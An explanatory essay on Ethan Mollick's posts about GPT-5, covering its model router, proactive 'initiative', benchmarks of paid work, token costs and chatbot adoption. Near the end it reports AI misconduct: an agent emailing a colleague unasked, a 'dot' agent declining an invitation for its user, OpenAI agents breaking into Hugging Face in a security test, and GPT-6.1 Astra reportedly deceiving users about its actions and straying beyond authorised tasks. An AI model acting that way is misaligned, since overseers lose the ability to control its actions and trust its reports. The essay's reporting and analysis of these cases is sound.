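# Ethan Mollick's "GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff" and "Mass Intelligence"

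## The two posts and GPT-5's automatic choice of model

Ethan Mollick is a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and has taught entrepreneurship. He wrote the bestselling book *Co-Intelligence* and writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter on the implications of AI. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he says that he writes every post himself and asks an AI for feedback only once he has a complete draft. In August 2025 he published two essays around the release of GPT-5, a new system from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

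"GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff" appeared on 7 August, the day of GPT-5's release. Mollick had already used the system through early access. He discloses that he takes no money from AI labs, that his only agreements with them are non-disclosure agreements, and that he does not show them his posts in advance. Early access could still influence him, because it is valuable to someone who writes about new models and the lab decides who gets it.

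In "GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff", Mollick claims that GPT-5 eases two common problems: most people do not know which AI model to use, and many do not know what to ask for. GPT-5 picks the model for them, and it also proposes and does work they never requested. The later essay, "Mass Intelligence", was published on 28 August. In it, Mollick argues that powerful AI is becoming about as easy to access as a Google search, that more than a billion people now use chatbots regularly, and that schools, hospitals, courts, companies and governments all developed when intelligence was scarce and expensive.

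Both essays rely on the idea of a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Mollick calls such a model a "Reasoner". Language models produce text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies measure and price AI use by the token. A reasoning model produces many tokens of working before its answer begins, so it is slower and costs more to run. The extra work helps on hard problems but adds little to a request for a synonym. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) uses token counts as a measure of thinking and reports that GPT-5 with reasoning beat o3, the company's previous reasoning model, while producing 50 to 80% fewer tokens.

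### From a menu to a router

Before GPT-5, getting a reasoning model in ChatGPT usually meant paying for a subscription and then choosing the right model from a menu called the model picker. The names were confusing. As Mollick points out, o3 was an excellent reasoning model and 4o a far less capable one, although 4o looks like the higher number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old picker a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all signed-in users, replacing five older models.

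OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its technical account of the release, describes two main models. A fast model, the successor to GPT-4o, answers most questions, and a reasoning model, the successor to o3, answers the harder ones. Software called a router chooses between them for each message based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limits, a smaller "mini" version of each model handles the remaining questions.

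OpenAI keeps training the router on records of when people switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and how often answers prove correct. The first two reflect what people like. Someone in a hurry may prefer the quick answer even when the slow one was right, so a router trained on preferences could shift toward quick answers without anyone at OpenAI having decided that it should. Outsiders cannot tell whether, or how far, this has happened.

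A router chooses a model for the user, whereas a model picker lets the user choose before asking. A router also differs from a single model that varies its own effort, answering easy questions at once and working longer on difficult ones, because it sends each question to one of several separate models. Users can notice when a conversation moves between models, since the models may differ in tone and in how often they make mistakes. The name "GPT-5" was also confusing because OpenAI used it both for the family of models and for the router in front of them. Paying users still had a picker and could select GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, from the first day.

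### The otter on the plane

Mollick tested the router by asking for an SVG image of an otter using a laptop on a plane. An SVG file describes a picture in code, shape by shape, so the model has to draw without seeing the result. About two thirds of the time, GPT-5 answered instantly, and Mollick guesses that it used its weakest model and least reasoning. The rest of the time, it thought for six or seven seconds and produced a much better otter. Adding "think hard" to the prompt made the better model more likely, though he doesn't say by how much. With that encouragement, GPT-5 could work on the picture for a good 30 seconds, and it added animated details he had not asked for.

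If each request is an independent draw with a two-thirds chance of the weak answer, a person who tries three times gets only weak answers with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. The chance of three good answers is 1/27, under 4%. In the other 18 cases out of 27, the person sees some of each. Most people ask once, so they have a two-thirds chance of getting the weak otter, with no sign that a better one was possible.

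Independence is an assumption, and Mollick does not report how many times he ran the prompt. More oddly, the choice varied even though the wording of the request, and therefore its real complexity and stated intent, stayed the same. Either the router's estimate of difficulty was noisy, or something beyond the four published signals affected the choice, such as deliberate randomness or changes OpenAI made during the test period. Mollick's own answer to how GPT-5 chooses was "I don't know".

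Mollick's verdict on 7 August was nonetheless favourable. He thought the automation would help most people, and might even shock them, because they had only used the weaker default and would now see what a reasoning model can do. For heavier users, he complained, GPT-5 was "somewhat arbitrary" about what counted as a hard problem.

### Launch week

The router broke on the first day. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Altman's explanation of 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Altman promised to adjust when the router switches models, show people which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Mollick had tested the system before the launch, so this fault cannot explain the uneven quality of his otters.

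By 9 August Mollick was blunter, writing in a post quoted by Willison that people who did not pay for model switching, or did not know to use it, would "sometimes get one of the worst AIs available" and sometimes the best, possibly within a single conversation. He cited a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that placed GPT-5 at high reasoning effort first and GPT-5 at minimal effort below GPT-4.1, an older model. These test settings correspond only roughly to what ChatGPT's router gave users. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* similarly reports that the model without reasoning did not appear to be nearly as much of a leap as the model with it. A larger gap between the two makes a wrong choice by the router worse for the user.

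According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer expensive requests toward cheap models. TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reports that subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, also complained about a limit of 200 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking.

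OpenAI made concessions within five days. On 12 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it introduced a choice between "Auto" (the router), "Fast" and "Thinking", raised the Plus allowance for GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week, and put GPT-4o back in the picker for all paying users. On 28 August Mollick wrote that OpenAI had not explained the practice well and that the router "did not work well at first", so that one person got a very smart answer from GPT-5 while another got a bad one. He still treated the router as part of how powerful AI was reaching more people.

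### How good routers are

Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of a company that sells AI software, told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, said in the same article that the idea is intuitive but "making it really work is very nontrivial".

A later benchmark bears You out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods with a very simple alternative, which is to send every question to whichever single model does best on average. In the part of the study that deals with cost, six routers faced questions from ten test sets. Five of them chose among the same 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the best. The study scores each router on two ratios:

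- Performance gain = (router's best average accuracy ÷ the single model's accuracy) − 1
- Cost saving = 1 − (router's cost ÷ the single model's cost), at the router's cheapest setting that still matches the single model's accuracy

The top results were a 4% gain in accuracy and a 31.7% saving in cost. So if GPT-5 alone got 60 questions in 100 right for $100, a top router could get about 62 right for the same money, or the same 60 for about $68. Either improvement is worth having, particularly for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

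Several routers, however, did worse than using no router. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but the comparison is loose because OpenRouter drew on its own pool of models. Methods that choose between just two models, the arrangement closest to ChatGPT's, had particular trouble saving money without losing accuracy.

In a separate test by Li and colleagues with 20 small models, two of the leading routers did poorly on questions that at most three of the models could answer, choosing one of those models less than a quarter of the time. Routers may succeed largely by telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and programming, and much less by spotting individual questions that need unusual treatment. Mollick's otter prompt looks like one of those questions, because it sounds like a child's request but is hard to do. The study suggests how difficult routing is,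 but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5's router works, since it did not include that router and benchmark questions differ greatly from everyday chat.

### What OpenAI's figures count

As evidence that the new arrangement was working, Altman reported on 10 August that "the percentage of users using reasoning models each day" had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users (quoted in Willison, 2025). "Mass Intelligence" describes this as the percentage of paying customers "who had used a Reasoner". But Altman's figures are daily shares, which include people only on the days they used a reasoning model. The share who had tried one at some point since the launch would be higher. Plus subscribers are also only one group of paying customers.

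A rise from 7% to 24% is more than threefold, and the free users' rise is at least sevenfold. It is hard to say how much of this the router caused, because OpenAI made several other changes within the same few days. It replaced a menu of puzzling names with one that said "Thinking". It opened reasoning to free users, almost none of whom had used it regularly before, though it warned that full access for them might take several days to arrive. It also raised the Plus limits on the day Altman gave the figures. Some users may have tried the new options just because they were new. The figures also count Plus users who picked GPT-5 Thinking by hand together with those the router sent there. To isolate the router's effect, OpenAI would have had to switch it off for a random group of users and compare them with the rest, and Altman's figures include no such comparison.

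The free-tier figure is the better evidence of the two. At launch OpenAI gave the model picker only to paid tiers, so free users' reasoning answers must have come mostly through the router, whether it classified a question as hard or detected a phrase like "think hard". But the figure reflects both automatic choice and new access to reasoning. It also means that 93% of free users got no reasoning on a given day. Perhaps they had no hard questions that day, but a count of users can't show whether questions went to the right model.

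### The router leaves the free tier

On 11 December 2025, with the release of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that costs about $5 a month. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that it did this "To maximize choice". This is a strange description, because OpenAI also wrote that users could "still" choose reasoning by hand, which means they already had that option. The change only removed an option, "Auto", which OpenAI could have kept on the list.

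WIRED broke the story and gave a fuller account, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI told WIRED that, based on user feedback, people on the Free and Go plans prefer the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, a key measure of success at OpenAI, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question and many people will not wait. The Decoder adds that reasoning is expensive to provide. In *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, Gizmodo suspects OpenAI of betting that many free users would never check which model they had.

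The point about daily users comes from one anonymous source, and the point about cost is an inference by journalists. Both are plausible, and a company will stop giving free users answers that cost it more and drive them away. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and OpenAI said it might bring it back for free users once the technology improves. The removal was a serious setback for Mollick's prediction, because the people he expected to benefit most, those who had never seen a reasoning model at work, had the router for only about four months.

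### Conversations with people in distress

OpenAI also began using the router for safety. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, some GPT-4o users objected to the answers they were getting. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a message copied by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat when the subject turned emotional. The system worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. In these cases the router could override the user's choice of model.

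Both The Decoder and Gizmodo count the loss of this routing among the drawbacks of the December change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, however, by 3 October the company had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, judged it as good as GPT-5 Thinking in conversations with distressed users, and begun sending those conversations to Instant when the user had chosen Auto or a model without reasoning. Free users in distress had therefore mostly lost the reasoning model two months before they lost the router. Whether that left them worse off depends on whether OpenAI's evaluation of its own fast model was right. OpenAI gave a similar justification in December, saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

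### Back toward one model

OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models "in the near future". Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman at the time that routing would probably last, because a company can upgrade a routed system one piece at a time. For a while OpenAI did both. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a fast model that could reason a little on harder questions, while an Auto setting still routed between that model and the slower one.

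OpenAI continued to favor speed. In January and February 2026 it twice shortened the standard thinking time of its reasoning model, and it said the January cut was made because users preferred faster responses. The January change also mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want the model to think longer, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. In June OpenAI let Plus and Pro users turn automatic switching on or off.

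The merger came a year after GPT-5, on 6 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now gives Plus and Pro users both instant answers and deeper ones. It wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, rather than a switch to another model with its own tone. These users set the amount of thought with a slider, while free users, on a smaller model, have a "Think" button. This removes the unpredictable choice of model that Mollick ran into with his otter. It also returns to users the job of judging how hard a question is, which he had been pleased to see GPT-5 take over.

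## Initiative: an AI that does more than it was asked

Mollick's other claim about GPT-5, which gave the post its title, concerns initiative: the system does or proposes things that the user did not ask for. His phrase "just does stuff" covers three behaviours:

- Filling in details that a vague request leaves open. Someone asks for a birthday poem, and the system settles the length, the rhymes and the jokes.
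- Producing extra work. Someone asks for a poem and also receives a guest list and a party budget.
- Taking next steps. The system proposes sending the invitations, or starts on them without waiting for an answer.

Every request leaves some details open, so every AI system has to fill them in, and a bad guess usually leads to nothing worse than a poem the user dislikes. Extra work takes the user time to read and check. Taking next steps carries the most risk because they can affect people outside the conversation, and some, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

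Initiative differs from ability, which is what a system can do when explicitly asked. It also differs from permission, which is what the user or developer allows, either in words or by giving the system access to an account. A system may be able to write a financial plan but never offer one. It may also use its permission to send email to send a message its owner did not want.

### Three trials

To open "GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff", Mollick pasted his first paragraph into ChatGPT and told it to "do something very dramatic" that would fit into the next paragraph. After 24 seconds, GPT-5 produced 14 sentences about its own powers, beginning "Thunderstruck. Here, watch. I build worlds." The first sentence has one word, the second two, and so on up to 14, and the first letters of the sentences spell THIS IS A BIG DEAL. (Mollick writes that the first words spell the phrase, but he means the first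 letters.) In most of the later sentences, almost every word also starts with the same letter.

Mollick asked for drama and left the form open, so the model filled in the rest. The trial is better evidence of ability than of initiative, since the hard part was satisfying several constraints at once while staying readable. The grammar is shaky in places, and the content is advertising, so the claim that "accurate advice awaits anyone anywhere" is not evidence that the advice is accurate.

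Next, Mollick asked GPT-5 Thinking for ten startup ideas suited to a former entrepreneurship professor, and told it to pick the best and "figure out what I need to do to win, do it". It gave him an idea, along with draft landing pages, LinkedIn copy and simple financials. He says he did not ask for these extras, though "do it" could cover almost anything a founder needs. GPT-5 then suggested and made further items, including spreadsheets, research plans and websites, asking for his guidance but continuing without it.

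The startup trial includes both extra work and next steps, and it is Mollick's best evidence of initiative. But the stakes were low. He mentions no messages to customers and no spending, so a bad guess would have wasted only his reading time. He also chose GPT-5 Thinking because he trusted the weaker versions "much less". Most free users got those weaker versions on most days, and these users probably include many of the people who don't know what to ask for.

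In his last trial, Mollick loosely asked GPT-5 for a "procedural brutalist building creator" in which he could drag and edit buildings. A couple of minutes later he had a working 3D program. He then typed variations of "make it better", and GPT-5 added neon lights, moving cars, ready-made building types, dramatic camera angles and a way to save. This is mostly an extreme case of filling in a vague request, because "make it better" doesn't specify an improvement. Mollick lists facade editing among the features he never asked for, although his first prompt had asked for a way to edit buildings.

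People who build software by chatting with an AI often fall into what Mollick calls a "doom loop", where each fix creates new errors. In his GPT-5 project, pasting in the error message always solved the problem, and he never looked at the code. A user can see that the buttons work, but not whether the program will lose saved files or whether another programmer could maintain it. Not knowing this hardly matters for a toy, but it would matter for a shop's payment page.

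These are one expert's trials of an early version, and he chose which ones to publish. He doesn't report running the same prompts on o3 or a rival system, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour was new.

### Does a proactive model lighten the burden?

Mollick argues that a model that suggests tasks and carries them out makes AI less of a burden for the many people who don't know what to ask for. Once a vague hint is enough, he says, the bigger question is "whether we will want to be in the loop". He adds that people are still needed to catch GPT-5's errors.

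Mollick bases his claim that people are short of ideas on his own experience of talking to them about AI. The claim is plausible, and OpenAI evidently agreed. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, presented a ChatGPT feature called Pulse as help for people who "don't think – or know how – to ask". But OpenAI was promoting the feature, so it was not neutral about whether people needed it.

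Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on whether vague requests work. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, they tested AI models on work tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations. In a side experiment, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

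Mollick concluded that he could "gesture vaguely at what I want" and that it "somehow" worked. It probably worked because any striking building would have pleased him. Vague requests work less well for a specific job, such as a client's budget, that has requirements the AI can't guess. They suit people who have no particular result in mind, and those are the people Mollick was worried about.

### A couple of hours for a team of MBAs

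Mollick thought the startup material good, though not perfect, and estimated that a team of MBAs would have needed "a couple hours" to produce it. He is well placed to judge, since he has been an entrepreneur and has taught the subject. But his estimate leaves out the time needed to check the material.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured both. On 220 tasks, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time. The expert needed 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, which works out at roughly 4.5 minutes. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. If an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the expected time is:

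4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

So the 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold, which saves about 44 minutes on a job of almost seven hours. On these figures, an AI saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons (113.5 ÷ 404). GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the job take the expert longer.

The formula treats every losing result as worthless, which is harsh because graders most often rated GPT-5's losing results "acceptable but subpar". It also ignores the harm from disastrous results, which makes it lenient, since graders classed about 3% of the failures as disastrous. The models did best on tasks of under two hours, so Mollick's estimate is more believable for a small job like his.

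AI did much worse on longer projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly real paid jobs, that took humans a median of 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The rejected work included web games that ran but looked unprofessional, so checking that software runs is not enough to judge its quality.

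Those scores are now out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from one project in forty to about two in five in 13 months. Mollick's startup trial made GPT-5 look far better at paid work in general than it was, but he was right about the direction of progress.

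Both benchmarks measure ability, though, and normally give the AI a full brief. Neither measures whether people want the work that an AI adds without being asked.

### Turning eagerness up or down

How much GPT-5 does on its own depends partly on its instructions. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025), which OpenAI published for developers on launch day, calls the balance between acting and waiting for guidance "agentic eagerness". To make the model less eager, a developer can lower the reasoning effort, say when the model should stop searching, and cap the number of tool calls (one sample prompt allows two). Telling the model that it may answer even if it might not be fully correct also helps.

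To make the model more eager, the developer raises the reasoning effort and tells it to keep going until it has solved the problem. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* tells the model not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The model should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and record it for the user afterwards.

That reasoning works for a draft but fails for a payment or a deleted file. Kotha and colleagues therefore advise developers to set a different threshold for each tool. Slight uncertainty should make the model check with the user before it uses a payment tool, while it should almost never stop to ask before using a search tool.

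Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested GPT-5 before launch and found that it could show too little initiative as well as too much. The model sometimes stopped to ask about next steps, which slowed down long tasks. Cursor got it to continue by explaining more about the product, including that users could undo or reject its edits. An instruction to be thorough, written for earlier models, made GPT-5 search repeatedly for things it already knew.

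Anyone can type such instructions into ChatGPT, but a person who doesn't know what to ask for probably won't know how to write them, and so gets whatever balance OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, for a later model, advises developers to describe the outcome and leave the model room to choose how to reach it, which is closer to how Mollick had been working. OpenAI still tells them to specify when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

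### Checking work one did not see done

Mollick was less comfortable five weeks after the GPT-5 post. In *On Working with Wizards* (One Useful Thing, 11 September 2025), he describes a move "from partners to audience". His book had recommended treating AI as a kind of co-worker and correcting its errors along the way. Now he typed a request, waited, and received impressive work without knowing how the system had made it.

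Mollick's most striking example is an academic paper that had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review. He asked GPT-5 Pro, a version for paying users, to critique the methods, find better ones and apply them. In under ten minutes it returned a detailed critique and pointed out a small error that nobody had noticed, involving numbers in two linked tables. Mollick confirmed the error, but he could not confirm that GPT-5 Pro had run all the other analyses it reported.

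He also had Claude turn a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop, and had Google's NotebookLM make a video about his own writing. He found no factual errors in any of the three. This is only limited reassurance, because even if one job in five contained a serious error, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³) of three clean jobs. He also knew the subjects well, so he was unusually likely to catch a mistake.

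Mollick recommends "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose, since nobody can verify everything. But he says that people most need these systems for the tasks they are least able to check, and that each time they hand over such a task, they lose a chance to build the expertise that checking requires. He admits that beginners will therefore find it hardest to follow his advice to develop an instinct for when AI fails.

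One reader replied that the secrecy is partly a design choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows its steps as it works, and the reader often interrupts it when it goes wrong. Showing the steps would help with Mollick's complaint about seeing only summaries, but a person would still need expertise to understand them, as he points out.

### When an agent should ask

By August 2026, Mollick was asking when AI should turn to people. In "Agency and Agents", published in One Useful Thing, he defines agency as "the initiative to act" and argues that AI no longer always waits for someone to give it work. His main evidence is a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models and data.

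In a small example of his own, Mollick asked two agents to help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He blames himself, because he had earlier given it permission to send email. That permission allowed more than he wanted the agent to do. The GPT-5 that drafted landing pages a year earlier had no chance to do this, at least in the trial he described.

He names four occasions on which an agent should involve a person:

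- Approval, before it spends money, contacts outsiders, opens sensitive material or does anything its managers have not authorised.
- Expertise, when someone knows more about part of the job.
- Variance, when the work needs a wider range of ideas. Mollick and his co-authors found that AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but that the ideas were very similar to one another.
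- Interest, when a decision is one that a person would enjoy making.

The point about variance also applies to his startup trial. GPT-5's winning idea may have been good, but other professors who typed the same request might have received a similar one.

Mollick and Lilach Mollick, his wife and research partner, call their proposal the "Twilight Factory". The name plays on the "dark factory", where machines do so much of the work that the owner can turn off the lights. The company StrongDM already applies this idea to software, under rules that no human writes or reviews the code. In a Twilight Factory, agents would still do most of the work, but a "facilitator" agent would decide when to bring people in.

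Mollick reports no trial of this proposal. A facilitator that misjudges what people care about will ask at the wrong times, and people who receive too many requests for approval may start agreeing without reading them. A reader objected that managers have no motive to keep enjoyable work for people if doing so makes automation less efficient. Mollick's practical argument to employers is that people who never make the interesting decisions won't develop the judgement the company will need from them later, but it is doubtful that employers will accept less efficient automation now for that later benefit.

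### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, which are agents that can take initiative. *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can suggest next steps or complete them, and that it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Users decide what their dot may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

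OpenAI first offered dots on expensive plans. Altman told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use them. On 2 December they reached Plus subscribers at no extra cost. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", which is almost exactly what Mollick had praised in GPT-5. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped $300 in price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves.

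That example puts the approval where Mollick would want it. It is harder to decide which ordinary messages need approval. When the journalist Casey Newton tested a dot, it declined a radio show's request because of a clash in his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Declining an invitation involves contact with an outsider, even if it seems routine, and some people would rather have moved the other appointment.

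The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it was shelving a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that the model reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Approval rules offer little protection against an agent that ignores them, and a user who relies on the agent's summaries may never learn that it did. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much better aligned.

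## Mass Intelligence: does powerful AI reach a billion people?

Three weeks after describing what GPT-5 could do, Mollick turned to who could use it. Mollick argues informally in "Mass Intelligence", but the essay comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. More than a billion people regularly use AI chatbots.
2. People who pay nothing now get powerful models, where they used to get older, smaller ones that often made mistakes.
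3. The cost of serving each extra user has collapsed, so companies can afford to give these models away.
4. Using the models well takes little skill.

Therefore, powerful AI is becoming as accessible as a Google search.

The four premises, even if true, don't show that a billion people use a powerful model. A billion people can use chatbots, and free users can have access to a powerful model, but many of them may not use it. A few days after GPT-5's launch, only 7% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day.

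### Who uses chatbots

Mollick reaches a billion by adding ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users to the "hundreds of millions more" on Google's Gemini chatbot and other services. This double-counts anyone who uses two chatbots, so his total was likely but not certain. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT alone had 1 billion weekly users, 43% more than in August 2025.

The best study of these users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* adds that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. That growth is some support for "mass", though fast growth from a small base can still leave most people in a country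 without the product.

### Access, use and gain

A count of weekly users doesn't distinguish someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe from someone who works with it all day. It also doesn't measure whether either of them is better off.

Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT messages so that no researcher needed to read them. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. In another classification, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither and were for things like personal reflection or play. Mollick's comparison with web search fits these results, since much of the use is looking things up, and many of those questions don't need a powerful model.

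Later research broadly agrees. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of four countries, found that personal use ranged from 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. Work and coursework made up much of the rest. The work share may have risen worldwide, as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites OpenAI data that put it at 37.3%.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by helping people make decisions. This is plausible, but they classified messages and did not track what happened to the people who sent them. Someone who acted on a wrong answer about a tax form would appear in the data as a user seeking information.

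Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think access is the easy part. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages: developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest and least certain because it often requires people to act together. Their slogan is "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what.

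Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* cites an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. These claims are compatible, because Epoch AI looks at how quickly people start using a technology and Narayanan looks at how much of their work they do with it.

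One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that some barriers fall quickly. They regret how few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models almost a year after the first one came out, but they credit GPT-5's automatic switcher with a dramatic rise in use. The obstacle was partly a bad menu, which OpenAI could replace in a day. A hospital would need longer to replace its procedures, and Mollick's four premises don't show that it will do so quickly.

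### From $50 to 14 cents

Mollick's evidence on cost is that a million tokens cost around $50 with GPT-4 when it came out, and around 14 cents with GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Developers pay separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-4* and OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano*, two pages for developers, give the list prices, but a single figure requires an assumption about the mix. With three tokens of input for each token of output, the average price is:

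(3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

The table applies this to both models and to some later ones. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Average at three to one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 37.50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after its July 2026 price cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
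| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 20.00 |

Mollick's 14 cents matches this mix, but his $50 matches one token of input for every two of output, and on that mix GPT-5 nano costs about 28 cents. His two figures imply a 357-fold fall, whereas using the same mix for both prices gives 273-fold on the first mix and 176-fold on the second. This hardly damages his argument, since even someone who paid only for output would have seen the price fall 150-fold.

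Mollick overstates the case more when he writes that a prompt anyone can now run for free would have cost dollars in 2023. The standard GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens at a time, including both the question and the answer. At $60 per million tokens, a prompt could cost at most 49 cents.

The choice of model matters more than the arithmetic. OpenAI recommends GPT-5 nano for tasks like summarising and classifying text. Mollick considers it much more capable than the original GPT-4, so he is tracking the price of roughly GPT-4's level of ability, which did collapse. The price of the best model fell much less. According to OpenAI's price list in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $20 on the three-to-one mix, a little over half the price of GPT-4.

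The cheapest models even became more expensive for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as roughly the successor to the nano models, but Luna cost three times as much as GPT-5 nano even after an 80% price cut. Buyers still got far more for their money. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task.

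### The cost of a long think

The price per token understates the cost of an answer that takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level, but more reasoning uses more tokens, so the answer costs more.

At list prices, GPT-5 nano can answer a 500-token question in 500 tokens for about 0.02 cents. If the model first works through 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which developers pay for as output, an answer of the same length costs 0.82 cents, about 37 times as much. A company can still afford to give that away. With the same amount of reasoning, the answer would cost $1.03 from GPT-6 Astra, and 20 such answers would use up a Plus subscriber's monthly $20.

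List prices are an imperfect guide to what OpenAI spends, since they may include a profit or be set below cost. But they may help explain why free users get unlimited chats with a small model but no access to long reasoning by the largest one.

Mollick also thought that low costs made advertising a possible way to pay for free use. He was right: in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for US users of the Free and Go plans. The need for ads also suggests that serving a billion users is expensive, even if each one costs very little.

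### Energy per prompt

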